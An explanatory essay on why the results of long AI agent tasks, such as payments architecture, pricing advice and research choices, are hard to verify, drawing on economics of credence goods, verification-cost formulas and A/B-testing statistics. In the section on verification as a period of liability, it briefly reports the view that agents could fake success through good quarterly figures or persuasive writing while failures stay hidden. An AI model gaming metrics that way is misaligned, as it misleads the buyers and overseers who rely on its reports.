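# Delayed, diffuse and counterfactual outcomes in long AI tasks

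## Checking the work and confirming that it helped

People increasingly give long pieces of work to AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out many steps with software tools and little supervision. Some of this work is easy to judge, such as a program that either passes its tests or fails them. The results of other work, such as strategy advice or the choice of a research direction, take months or years to arrive, consist of many small effects that nobody notices individually, or can be judged only against what would have happened under a different choice. The person who ordered the work can then read every page, find no mistakes, and still not know whether it helped. This uncertainty makes it hard to decide whether to rely on the agent again. It also affects AI developers, who find it much easier to train systems on work whose success they can confirm quickly.

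### Three cases

In one invented case, a company that processes card payments asks an AI agent to choose the architecture of its new payments system, that is, which parts the software has, where the record of each transfer is stored, and how the parts exchange messages. The agent returns a forty-page design and a small working prototype. On delivery day the company's engineers can check that the design covers every type of payment on their list, that the components work together, and that the prototype handles 500 payments a second without losing or doubling any. They cannot check how the system will cope when the company adds a second currency in eighteen months, how many extra hours each later change will take because of how the agent divided the system, or whether a simpler design would have done the job for less. In *What's Easy Now?*, Brooker expects architecture to stay hard for coding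 agents because it calls for human judgment, but expects system software to become easy because formal specifications and automated tests give an agent plenty of feedback.

A chain of 200 shops asks an agent for pricing advice, and the agent recommends lower prices on about 300 staple foods and slightly higher prices on everything else. The chain's analysts can rerun the arithmetic, confirm that the agent used the right sales records, and check its estimates of how shoppers respond to price against last year's data. But the chain wants to know whether the advice raises profit. Any gain will be a few pence on each of millions of baskets, in a year when the weather, a rival's new shops and rising food prices also affect takings.

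The last case is a research team that asks an agent which project to take up next. The agent reads the literature, compares five candidates and recommends one that it expects to take eighteen months. Within a few days the team can check that the papers in the agent's summary exist and support it, that nobody seems to have published the result already, and that the budget covers the equipment. Finding out whether the project leads anywhere will take the eighteen months and probably some years more, because the value of a finding depends on what other people build on it. Even then the team will know very little about the four projects it turned down. Skill at picking promising questions is usually called *research taste*. A LessWrong post, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, reports a common argument that the feedback loops for this skill are so long that even peer review often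 fails to show how much an idea will matter.

### Terms

The payments company, the shop chain and the research team are all *buyers*, meaning people or organisations that delegate a task and expect to benefit from it. So is an employee who asks an agent for a memo, whether or not money changes hands. *Ground truth* is the fact that settles whether a piece of work or a forecast was right. For a forecast of tomorrow's weather, it is the weather that occurs. For the payments architecture, it is the system's record of failures and maintenance costs over its years of use, compared with the record another design would have produced.

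*Review effort* is the labour of inspecting the output, regardless of how long its results take to appear. *Feedback latency* is the time between delivery of the work and when ground truth becomes available.

A *diffuse outcome* consists of many small effects on many people or measures, each hard to tell from noise, like the chain's few pence per basket. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the decision been different, and the effect of a decision is the difference between that and what did happen. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, only one of which ever happens. A *one-off decision* is one that a single party takes once, with no group of similar cases for comparison. The research team's choice fits that description closely. The chain's price change fits it less well, because 200 shops could charge different prices for a while, which gives the chain options that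 the research team lacks.

### Reading time and waiting time

The phrase "hard to verify" often covers both review effort and feedback latency, but either can be large while the other is small.

Some outputs are far easier to check than to produce. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of competition mathematics problems, whose answers anyone with the answer key can check at a glance, and code that comes with thorough tests. Proofs are another example. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out that proofs are hard for a language model to produce, but a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, can verify them.

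The length of a formal proof hardly affects how much work people must do to check it. According to the newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic used its model Claude to cut a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 working years to read the long version and more than five working weeks to read the short one. Lean checks the steps in either version, so people only have to make sure that the formal statement and its definitions really express the Riemann Hypothesis. The check may take a computer a while, but once it finishes there is no later outcome to wait for.

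Suppose a one-page memo advises the shop chain to close its twelve smallest shops and spend the savings on home delivery. A manager reads it in five minutes, agrees with the arithmetic and finds the reasoning sensible. It takes perhaps two years for the leases to run out, the delivery service to attract customers and the accounts to show the result. Rereading the memo or giving it to ten reviewers would not shorten that wait.

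Other work takes a lot of effort to review but involves no wait. A translation of a 900-page maintenance manual may take a bilingual reviewer weeks to check, but all its mistakes are present when it arrives. The payments architecture has both problems, because a reviewer must inspect forty dense pages and its weaknesses emerge only after years of use. Review effort and latency both add to the buyer's cost of verification, but spending more helps only with review effort. A buyer can hire more reviewers or use other AI systems, which get cheaper every year, to read the work.

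### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists found much the same gap in markets for repairs and medical care. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear only after purchase or use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). The buyer of a credence good is still unsure of its quality even after using it.

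The standard examples come from car repair and dentistry. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* observes that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones had worn out, so the customer cannot tell from a smooth drive home whether the car needed the repair. Bad results can also mislead. A wisdom tooth may start to ache even though it was sound at the last check-up, so the ache does not prove that the dentist neglected it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in their 2006 survey, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, that customers still worry after the repair is done and paid for.

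A single delivery from an AI agent can combine search, experience and credence goods. The payments prototype is a search good, since the engineers can test it before they commit to it. The architecture as a whole is an experience good, because the company learns its faults by using it over time. Whether a different architecture would have cost less is a credence matter, as the company will only ever run one. The shop chain can inspect the agent's analysis and see the year's profit in its accounts, but it can't know how much of that profit came from the new prices unless it arranges some comparison. The research team will learn by experience how its chosen project went, but will have to take it on trust that the other four were worse. If the project fails, it may still have been a good choice, as with the patient with the toothache.

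The comparison with garages is imperfect because a mechanic can see whether the brake shoes had worn out, while an AI agent that recommends a research project probably does not know whether the project will succeed, and neither does anybody else. Much of the theory of credence goods concerns fraud, and the 2006 survey covers the conditions under which experts have an incentive to exploit what their customers do not know. Honesty would solve most of the car owner's problem, but it would help the research team less, because the agent could usefully tell them how unsure it is and they would still have to wait for the outcome.

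### Other reasons why work is hard to verify

Work can be hard to verify for reasons other than delay, diffusion and missing counterfactuals, and those reasons call for different remedies. *Benchmarking real work*, a LessWrong post on testing AI systems, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and distinguishes two sources of fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check whether it was met. The venture firm Founder Collective instead divides the difficulty into slow feedback (diets, investments, career advice), subjective standards and scarce data.

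Even a perfect check can fail if the goals are unclear. Another LessWrong post, *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, describes a hypothetical AI system that gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is the best choice by the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper still cannot verify this, because people do not understand their own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. The shop chain has a mild form of this problem if its directors have never decided whether they want profit this year or loyal customers in five years.

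Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, list verifiability as one of eleven characteristics of a delegated task and define it as the relative difficulty and cost of validating the outcome. Mathematical proofs and formal verification of code are at the high end and allow delegation without trust, while open-ended research is at the low end and, they say, needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. Such oversight suits work that is expensive to inspect. It does much less for the research team, which could pay for any amount of it on delivery day and learn little more about the project's eventual worth. They also list duration, but this refers to how long the task takes to carry out. An agent might choose the team's next project in an afternoon, long before anyone could tell whether the choice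 was a good one.

The difficulties separate more cleanly by what a buyer gains from inspecting harder and from waiting longer:

| Difficulty | Example | Inspecting harder | Waiting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly inspection | Translation of a 900-page manual | Finds the mistakes | Adds little |
| Unclear goal or matter of taste | A logo; the fridge | Helps once buyers know what they want | Adds little |
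| Delay | The research team's chosen project | Adds little | Shows how the project went |
| Diffusion | A few pence on each basket | Adds little | Helps only if many more measurements come in |
| Missing counterfactual | The four projects the team turned down | Adds little | Adds almost nothing |

Real tasks combine problems from several rows, and these problems make each other worse. The longer the chain waits for its profit figures, the more else will have changed, and the harder it will be to tell how much the new prices contributed. Scarce data, Founder Collective's third heading, is a problem mostly in the last two rows, where one party makes a single decision and has no other cases to average over.

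The harm done by a late answer depends on reversibility, which Tomašev and colleagues list separately. They contrast an email draft, which anyone can discard, with a financial trade or a deleted database. The chain can restore its old prices within a week if it comes to doubt the advice. After two years of transactions in the new format, the payments company would face a long and risky migration, so a late answer would help it much less.

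### How long the tasks are now

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to describe how difficult a task AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the expert.

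METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information, says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

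Any such number has a wide margin of error. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, the upper bound for the model Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. METR had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update adds much longer tasks. This should help, although the human times for these tasks also appear to be estimates.

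For a buyer with a strategy question, the choice of tasks matters more than the margin of error. METR based its earlier figures on self-contained, well-specified problems, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can apply. Feedback on such tasks is almost immediate. METR says that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is assessed holistically.

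Figures from inside companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A commentator's essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, where the OpenAI figure includes the essay's own adjustments. It puts benchmark-based estimates more than thirty times higher. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who come to a task without context, while a company's own staff would often finish the same task much faster. All these figures measure whether the agent completed the task and don't show whether the finished work helped the research.

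The November update tested judgment directly. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests cover more of the research team's work than a coding benchmark does, but the researchers still judged each design only by reading it. To learn whether a design was useful, METR would have had to build the evaluation, run it on several generations of models and see whether the results changed anybody's mind.

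## What changes when results take months or years

METR would have had to wait a long time to learn whether those designs were useful. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose a formula for the price of such a wait in their February 2026 working paper, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They argue that AI will soon make tasks very cheap to carry out, and that people's capacity to check the quality of the results will then limit growth.

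### Verification as a period of liability

They define the cost of verifying a task as follows:

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

The wage is what the expert who verifies the work could earn by doing something else. In their examples, feedback latency ranges from milliseconds, for an error that a programmer's software reports, to years, for a venture capital investment. Experience is the practice, context and familiarity with unusual cases that the expert builds up over a career. They divide the cost by experience, arguing that a seasoned expert can intuit or simulate how a slow task will turn out and so does not need to wait as long.

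Buyers can afford to verify a task only if doing so costs less than their verification budget, the most they would pay for assurance. This requires the expert's experience to exceed wage × latency ÷ budget. If latency rises from one month to eighteen, the buyer needs an expert with eighteen times the experience or a budget eighteen times as large.

The equation for how experience grows limits the first option. In its simplest version, a person's stock of experience rises with time spent working or practising and loses a fixed fraction each year as skills fade. If that fraction is 10%, someone who practises full-time forever approaches but never exceeds ten years' worth of experience. So at any given budget, some tasks are too slow for even the best expert. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme end of this range a structural blind spot.

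More experience may not make verification cheaper either, because experienced people are paid more. Suppose wages are proportional to experience raised to the power of 1.5. Doubling an expert's experience then multiplies the wage by 2.8 and the cost of verification by 1.4. Catalini and colleagues expect something like this in fields at the frontier, where the few people who can judge the work can charge a lot.

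Latency in the formula is "the duration of liability during which an error remains undetected", so it can be eighteen months even when checking takes far less time. A venture capital partner who approves an investment after a short review stays answerable for it until the company succeeds or fails, and the partner's fee mostly pays for carrying that responsibility. Catalini and colleagues conclude that corporate strategy, macroeconomic policy and venture capital are mostly too expensive to audit, even when the review takes little time. They also think agents can easily fake success in these fields, by doing well on quarterly figures or writing persuasively while the failure stays hidden for years.

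The formula has no term for active review time, so it assigns the same verification cost to a forty-page architecture and a one-page memo if their results take equally long to arrive and the same expert judges them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) makes the opposite simplification, treating verification as costly effort on a single task with no delay.

A wage is also an awkward measure of liability. At $150 an hour, eighteen months of working time comes to $432,000 before any discount for experience, but this assumes the expert does nothing else in that period. A partner can be answerable for thirty investments at once while reviewing only one at a time. The damage from a bad payments design also doesn't grow when the engineer who approved it gets a pay rise. Catalini and colleagues account for damage on the other side of the comparison, in the budget,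 which rises when laws or insurers make a company pay for its failures. Where the company can escape most of the cost, they expect the budget to collapse and the work to go ahead without expert checking.

### What a late discovery costs

An invented example, not taken from the paper, shows the effect of delay when review is the same. An agent makes two decisions for the payments company, and an engineer spends two hours reviewing each, at a cost of $300. Each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one costs the company $20,000 a month until somebody finds the mistake. The first decision sets how often the system retries a failed payment, and a mistake would show up in the monthly accounts after one month. The second sets how the system stores past transfers, and a mistake would show up only after eighteen months, when the company adds its second currency.

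The expected loss is the chance of a mistake × its monthly cost × the months until discovery. That is 0.10 × $20,000 × 1 = $2,000 for the first decision and 0.10 × $20,000 × 18 = $36,000 for the second. Comparing only the cost of review would make the two decisions look equally easy to verify.

The loss grows in proportion to the delay, as in the formula of Catalini and colleagues, but here the delay is multiplied by the chance and size of the damage. Dividing by experience also has a more concrete meaning in this example. An expert can't make the results arrive sooner but may catch some mistakes on delivery day, and the rest will still run for the full eighteen months. To bring the expected loss on the second decision down to $2,000, the expert would have to catch 17 of every 18 mistakes, or about 94%. The company could find out whether it had such an expert only by comparing the expert's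 verdicts with results that had already come in.

When mistakes take longer to discover, even weak reviews are worth buying. An extra hour of the engineer's time costs $150. To be worth that, it must lower the chance of a mistake by 0.75 percentage points if the mistake would take a month to discover, but by only about 0.04 points if it would take eighteen months. The research team would also find an hour of reading worthwhile if it improved the choice of project by that little, but the team can't tell whether the extra hour improves the choice at all.

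The example leaves out things that would usually make the loss larger. If the monthly cost grew by 5% a month as transfers piled up in the wrong format, the expected loss over eighteen months would be about $56,000. The company would also have to pay for the migration after finding the mistake. The 10% is the least certain number, because the company has to estimate it from earlier decisions, whose results also take time to appear.

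### Decisions that nobody can judge yet

Suppose the company's agents make 40 slow decisions of this kind every month. When the first results arrive, at month eighteen, 40 × 18 = 720 decisions are awaiting results. The number then stays at 720, as new decisions replace those whose results have arrived. This is an example of Little's law from queueing theory, by which the average number of items in a queue equals their arrival rate times their average wait. At a 10% error rate, about 72 of the waiting decisions are wrong, and together they cost the company $1.44 million a month.

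AI agents make it easy to raise the rate of decisions, because they work fast and a company can run many at once. At 400 decisions a month, the backlog is 7,200.

| | Results after 1 month | Results after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per decision | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Expected loss per decision | $2,000 | $36,000 |
| Unjudged decisions at 40 a month | 40 | 720 |
| Unjudged decisions at 400 a month | 400 | 7,200 |
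| Review time at 400 a month | 800 hours a month | 800 hours a month |

Review also grows tenfold, from 80 hours a month to 800. The company can employ about five engineers to review full-time, or it can review only some of the decisions. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to ration expert attention by using samples and automated tests instead of full audits. Sampling saves hours but doesn't reduce the backlog, because an engineer who reads one decision in ten still waits eighteen months to learn whether each of those was right.

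Making decisions at a higher rate eventually brings more evidence. From month eighteen the company receives 400 results a month instead of 40, enough to estimate an error rate quite well. But the first result comes no sooner, and by then the company has made ten times as many decisions without feedback.

How much this matters depends on whether the mistakes are independent. If they are, about 720 of the 7,200 decisions will be wrong, and the number will rarely fall outside the range from 670 to 770. But if the decisions all come from one model, which may have a bad habit such as splitting every system into too many parts, the same 10% chance of error could mean one chance in ten that all 7,200 are wrong. People have bad habits too, but a dozen architects at one company will have different ones.

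Zillow, an American property website, suffered a loss of roughly this kind. Catalini and colleagues cite its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, which collapsed in 2021. Its pricing model had systematically overvalued houses in a changing market, so each purchase added to a risk the company did not yet see.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

By the time the results arrive, the buyer has probably moved on to a newer model, so they come too late to help decide whether to keep using the agent. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it would double five times in eighteen months. The first results would then describe a model that could manage tasks only about one thirty-second as long as those its successors can manage.

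Suppose the payments company switches to a new model every six months. The results of decisions it makes with the first model, in months 0 to 6, arrive in months 18 to 24, when it is using the fourth. Each later model's results also arrive three models later, so the company never has results for the model it will use for its next decision.

If a model is replaced before the delay has passed, none of its results arrive while it is in service. With an 18-month delay, a company that kept each model for two years would get results only in the last six months, and only for decisions made in the first six. Quick feedback avoids this problem, so a company that uses an agent to fix bugs can collect a useful record within a week of switching models.

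The old record still has some value, because successive models from one developer may share training data and weaknesses, and the buyer's own instructions and tools may carry over. But a new model can be worse at something its predecessor did well. The buyer has to guess how much of the record still applies, which gets harder the more the models differ. Keeping an old model for longer would give cleaner evidence, but the buyer would have to pass over a better one. Many buyers will renew based on early signals, such as how convincing their staff found the advice.

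Human advisers change too, but a consultant after twenty years of work is still recognisably the person who gave the early advice. Catalini and colleagues expect AI systems to learn from what happens in the world through continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself from new results after its release. Such an agent could carry its own record forward as the consultant does, but it would have to wait as long as its users for the results.

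### Whether experience shortens the wait

Better monitoring can shorten the wait if faults give early signs. If they don't, experience is the main way, under the formula, to make slow work easier to verify. How much it helps depends on whether long practice teaches people to foresee slow results.

In the equations of Catalini and colleagues, experience grows with education, hours of work and simulated practice, regardless of whether the worker ever sees the results of that work. An investor with ten years of practice has the same stock of experience whether investments pay off after a month or after nine years. The text also describes juniors learning from failures in production and from watching senior colleagues, but the equations don't include this kind of learning.

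Psychologists who study expertise treat feedback as a condition for trustworthy intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make quick decisions, had long disagreed about expert intuition. In a joint 2009 article, they agreed that it deserves trust only if the environment contains regularities and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn them. Firefighting meets these conditions, but stock picking and long-range political forecasting do not. Robin Hogarth similarly distinguished kind learning environments, in which people get prompt and accurate feedback, from wicked ones, in which feedback is missing, late or misleading.

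A better measure of experience would therefore count the results that have come back. Someone who makes four big decisions a year for fifteen years has made 60. If results take three years, 48 have come back. If they take ten years, 20 have, and if they take fifteen, none have. The expert also has to be there to see the results. A consultant who moves to a new client every six months may never hear how any of her recommendations turned out, but under the equations above she would still count as very experienced.

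Experiments with simulated firms let researchers vary the delay and keep everything else the same. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020), members of the public and experienced managers ran a simulated service firm, with different delays between adopting a strategy and seeing its full effects. When several strategies were viable, longer delays led both groups towards inefficient ones. The managers were more confident in their existing beliefs, and they did worse than the other participants when the firm did not work as those beliefs implied. The formula does not account for this, because in it more experience can only help.

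In the experiment behind *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, participants managed a new product in a simulated market several times. Even with this practice, they did poorly compared with what was possible. They did much worse in versions of the market where their own decisions had strong knock-on effects, and experience did not reduce that difference.

The evidence is mixed on whether players do poorly because of delay or because of the general complexity of these games. The clearest evidence for delay comes from *Effects of systemic complexity factors on task difficulty* (2015), in which players managed a stock of goods. Delay was the only complicating factor that lowered scores by itself, and longer delays lowered them more. Feedback loops and nonlinear relationships did little harm unless combined with delay. But in the new-product market, performance fell sharply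 as the feedback became more complex.

These games also fit the whole delay into a single sitting. The player still remembers the decision when the result arrives and can try again a few minutes later. A retail director who closes twelve shops may have changed jobs by the time the effect appears in the accounts, and will probably never make the same decision again. The games therefore probably understate how hard it is to learn from slow results, although real managers have colleagues and written records that the players lack.

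Catalini and colleagues recommend simulated practice as a way to build experience without the wait. They concede that people cannot use it to go beyond current knowledge, because AI can automate any task that can be simulated perfectly. Nobody has a simulator that could predict which of the research team's five projects will matter in ten years.

People can also learn from other people's past results. Catalini and colleagues want archives of past outcomes and registries of incidents, among other infrastructure, because such records make it quicker to settle whether a claim was right. An analyst at the shop chain could read the plans for a hundred past shop closures at other retailers, predict how each affected profits, and compare the predictions with the accounts within a few weeks. The research team could try the same with old grant proposals, but it would have more trouble because the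 archive would show what became of funded projects and very little about the others.

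## Effects spread too thinly to measure

An archive of past shop closures is useful because closing a shop has a visible effect on a retailer's accounts, but taking two pence off a pint of milk has no such effect. Suppose the chain has two million regular customers, who each bring in an average of £1.50 of profit a week, and the agent's new prices add 3p to that. The gain is 2%, or about £3.1 million a year. But the weekly profit from a single customer varies far more than 3p, with a standard deviation of perhaps £6, because people skip a week or buy food for a wedding. The gain would also be hard to see in the chain's total profit, which might change by 10% from one year to the next for other reasons, five times as much as the gain.

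### How many customers a test needs

Averaging over many people makes a small gain easier to see. Suppose the chain charges the new prices to one random group of customers and the old prices to another. The difference between the two averages has a standard error, its typical distance from the truth, of the standard deviation × √(2 ÷ customers per group). By convention, analysts call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. For a test to cross that line 80% of the time, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. Statisticians call this 80% the test's power. Rearranging gives the size of the test:

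customers per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, round 15.7 up to 16. For the chain, £6 ÷ 3p is 200, and 15.7 × 200² is 628,000, so a one-week test needs about 628,000 customers in each group, or nearly two-thirds of all its customers. Because the formula squares the ratio, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

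The chain may also want to know which of two agents gives better advice. If one adds 3p and the other 2p, the test has to detect a difference of 1p, which takes 5.7 million customers per group, but the chain has two million customers. Running the test for more weeks would help, but less than adding new customers, because people who spend heavily in one week tend to do so in the next.

These figures assume that the chain can charge two customers different prices for the same milk. It can't do that in a physical shop, so it would have to compare shops. Customers of the same shop share its weather, roadworks and manager, so 100 shops on each side give much less information than a million separate customers would. If yearly profit growth differs between shops with a standard deviation of 10%, detecting a 2% gain takes about 390 shops per group, but the chain has only 200 in total.

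### How many years a buyer would have to wait

A buyer without a comparison group can only watch its own results. The gain adds up in proportion to the number of years, while independent yearly noise adds up in proportion to the square root of that number, so the gain eventually stands out:

years = (z ÷ (yearly gain ÷ yearly noise))²

For advice worth 2% a year against 10% annual noise, it takes (2 ÷ 0.2)² = 100 years for the gain to reach z = 2, or two standard errors above zero. Checking the accounts monthly doesn't shorten this, because each month contains a twelfth of the gain but more than a quarter of the noise. It still takes 1,200 months.

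The 100-year estimate is optimistic because it gives the buyer only about an even chance of seeing a significant result. An 80% chance takes 196 years. The formula also assumes that the buyer knows what average profit would have been without the advice.

| Gain in profit | Customers per group, one-week test | Years of watching total profit (z = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,512,000 | 400 |
| 2% | 628,000 | 100 |
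| 5% | 100,000 | 16 |
| 10% | 25,000 | 4 |
| 20% | 6,300 | 1 |

If advice raised profit by a fifth, the increase would show up in the accounts fairly soon. But an established company has probably already found most changes that large.

### What advertisers found

Large advertisers have better data than most buyers of advice will ever have, but they also struggle to measure small effects. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online adverts. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers. The standard deviation of a person's purchases was commonly ten times the average. The median confidence interval for the return on investment, meaning profit as a percentage of the campaign's cost, was more than 100 percentage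 points wide. A campaign with a true return of 25% could easily produce an interval from a 25% loss to a 75% gain.

Their earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), analyzes a typical campaign that costs 14 cents a person. At a profit margin of 50%, the campaign must raise sales by 35 cents a person to return 25%. Sales average $7 a person with a standard deviation of $75, so the ratio of noise to effect is 214, close to the chain's. With two million people split evenly between those shown the ads and those not, the advertiser would usually detect that the campaign had some effect. With 200,000, it would miss the effect 74% of the time.

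Finding out whether the campaign made money is much harder. It breaks even at 28 cents, so the advertiser has to detect a difference of 7 cents, which by the formula above takes about 18 million people per group. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a return of 50% from a return of zero.

Advertisers also can't solve the problem by collecting more data without random assignment. Lewis and Rao describe adverts aimed at people who were already 10% more likely to buy. The difference in purchases between those who see the adverts and those who don't is then about 600 times the effect of the adverts, and a bigger sample would only give a more precise estimate of that difference.

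Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. But the closest comparison they draw is with management consulting, where the first randomised trial found a positive effect but could not measure the return precisely. They also found that similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, as one would expect if nobody can tell which amount is right.

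Effects spread thinly across many users remain hard to measure despite ten years of better tools. Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, report eight experiments on websites with a median of 2.4 million users. Even these lacked the statistical power to measure revenue per user or the share of visitors who bought something, so the experimenters had to use measures such as clicks instead.

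### Why the sum of small gains is too high

A test that is too small can mislead a buyer even when its result is significant. If the chain tests its 3p gain on only 10,000 customers per group, the standard error is 8.5p and only a difference above 16.6p counts as significant. Any significant gain is therefore at least five times the true one, an exaggeration called the winner's curse. A study published in 2023 reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test three times, each with about two million users or more, and estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none distinguishable from zero.

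The curse matters more for AI agents than for human advisers because an agent can propose hundreds of small changes with little effort. Suppose an agent runs the chain's online shop and tests 200 changes in a year. The true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1% of profit, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1%. The agent keeps every change with a statistically significant gain, which will be about 17 of them. Their measured gains will add up to 4.3%, but their true gains will add up to only about 2.2%, because a change is more likely to pass when noise inflates its measured gain.

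In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen (2018) studied this inflation of totals at Airbnb. *MUSE* (2025) summarises their remedy as an estimator that adjusts the total for the bias from adding up only significant results. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that this bias persists even with infinitely many experiments, because luck tends to inflate the measured effect of each new winner.

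Another correction shrinks each measured gain according to how reliable it is:

corrected gain = measured gain × (spread of true effects)² ÷ ((spread of true effects)² + (measurement error)²)

In the example the two quantities are equal, so the chain should halve every gain. But this correction depends on the spread of the true effects, which the chain can only estimate. *Overcoming the winner's curse*, from Amazon, proves that a correction of this kind removes the bias if the company's prior beliefs about the effects are right. If the chain overestimates its agent's ideas, it will shrink the gains too little.

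### Keeping some customers on the old version

A long-running holdout avoids the problem more directly. The chain picks, say, 5% of its online customers at random and gives them none of the year's changes. At the end of the year it makes a single comparison between them and everybody else and reports the result whatever it is, so it doesn't select for lucky winners. Eppo, which sells software for such experiments, lists two other reasons besides the winner's curse why summed effects come out too high. The novelty of a change wears off, and changes that interact tend to cancel part of each other's effect. The holdout comparison accounts for both.

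A holdout also makes the effect easier to detect. In the example, the total gain is about 17 times the average gain from one change, so detecting it takes nearly 300 times fewer customers. A small holdout loses part of that advantage, because most of the noise in the comparison comes from the smaller group. The chain learns only the combined effect of the changes, so if the total is disappointing, it still doesn't know which of the 17 to undo.

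The holdout also has to last long enough. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which draws on a workshop with staff from 15 online platforms, say experiments usually last between three days and three months. They describe a Facebook holdout whose users saw posts ranked without some of the usual quality checks, such as the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, but changes to content quality were one area where they expected them.

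A holdout costs money because somebody has to maintain the old version and the held-out customers miss any real improvement. It is also practical only when a buyer can serve two versions at once. The payments company, for example, built only one architecture, so it can't run 5% of its transfers through another.

### Sharing out the credit

Even when the total effect is measured precisely, it can be unclear how much each agent contributed. Suppose one agent sets a retail chain's prices and another writes its adverts. New prices alone would add £1 million to profit, and so would new adverts alone, but together they add £4 million because the adverts tell shoppers about the prices. Dropping either agent would reduce profit by £3 million, so each agent's developer can truthfully claim £3 million, and the claims add up to £6 million, more than the total gain.

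The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Here it gives each agent £2 million. That may be a fair way to split a bonus, but it is the wrong number for deciding whether to keep the pricing agent, because dropping that agent would cost £3 million.

To find these figures, the chain would need four groups of customers: one that gets neither change, one that gets both, and one for each change alone. Three changes would need eight groups, and ten would need 1,024. Detecting the extra gain from a combination takes four times as many customers as detecting an average effect of the same size. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) finds the same problem when companies run many experiments on the same users. Interactions between the changes bias the estimate for each one and hide the best combination.

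Human decisions make the effect even harder to measure. A pricing manager who overrides the agent in shops where its prices look wrong may be producing much of the gain or losing some of it. The accounts record only the prices customers paid, not who set them. The chain could record each override, but to measure the effect of the overrides it would still need some shops where the manager could not change the agent's prices.

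### Pooling the results of many buyers

Buyers could detect an effect sooner by pooling their results. A single AI model may advise thousands of companies, which no human consultant could do. The 100 years in the earlier example are 100 buyer-years, so 100 chains that take similar advice could reach the same z in one year, provided that each chain's noise is independent of the others'.

Profits at different chains usually aren't independent. If a tenth of the variance in profit comes from things that affect every chain at once, such as a recession, then no number of chains could bring the wait below ten years. A comparison with similar chains that did not use the agent would cancel the shared part, but chains that choose to use an agent probably differ from those that don't.

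The buyers would also have to share their data. The model's developer may see the advice but rarely sees the accounts, and rival chains have little reason to show each other their profits. Lewis and Rao could not name the advertisers they studied. Kohavi and colleagues could not register their plans publicly beforehand because that would have disclosed the websites' traffic. Their community project pooled tests from volunteers for more than a year and a half and produced the eight experiments that Vermeer and colleagues report. Pooling can also hide the benefit of advice when the buyers compete. If two rival chains take the same advice and each wins customers from the other, their average gain may be close to zero, although each would have done worse by ignoring it.

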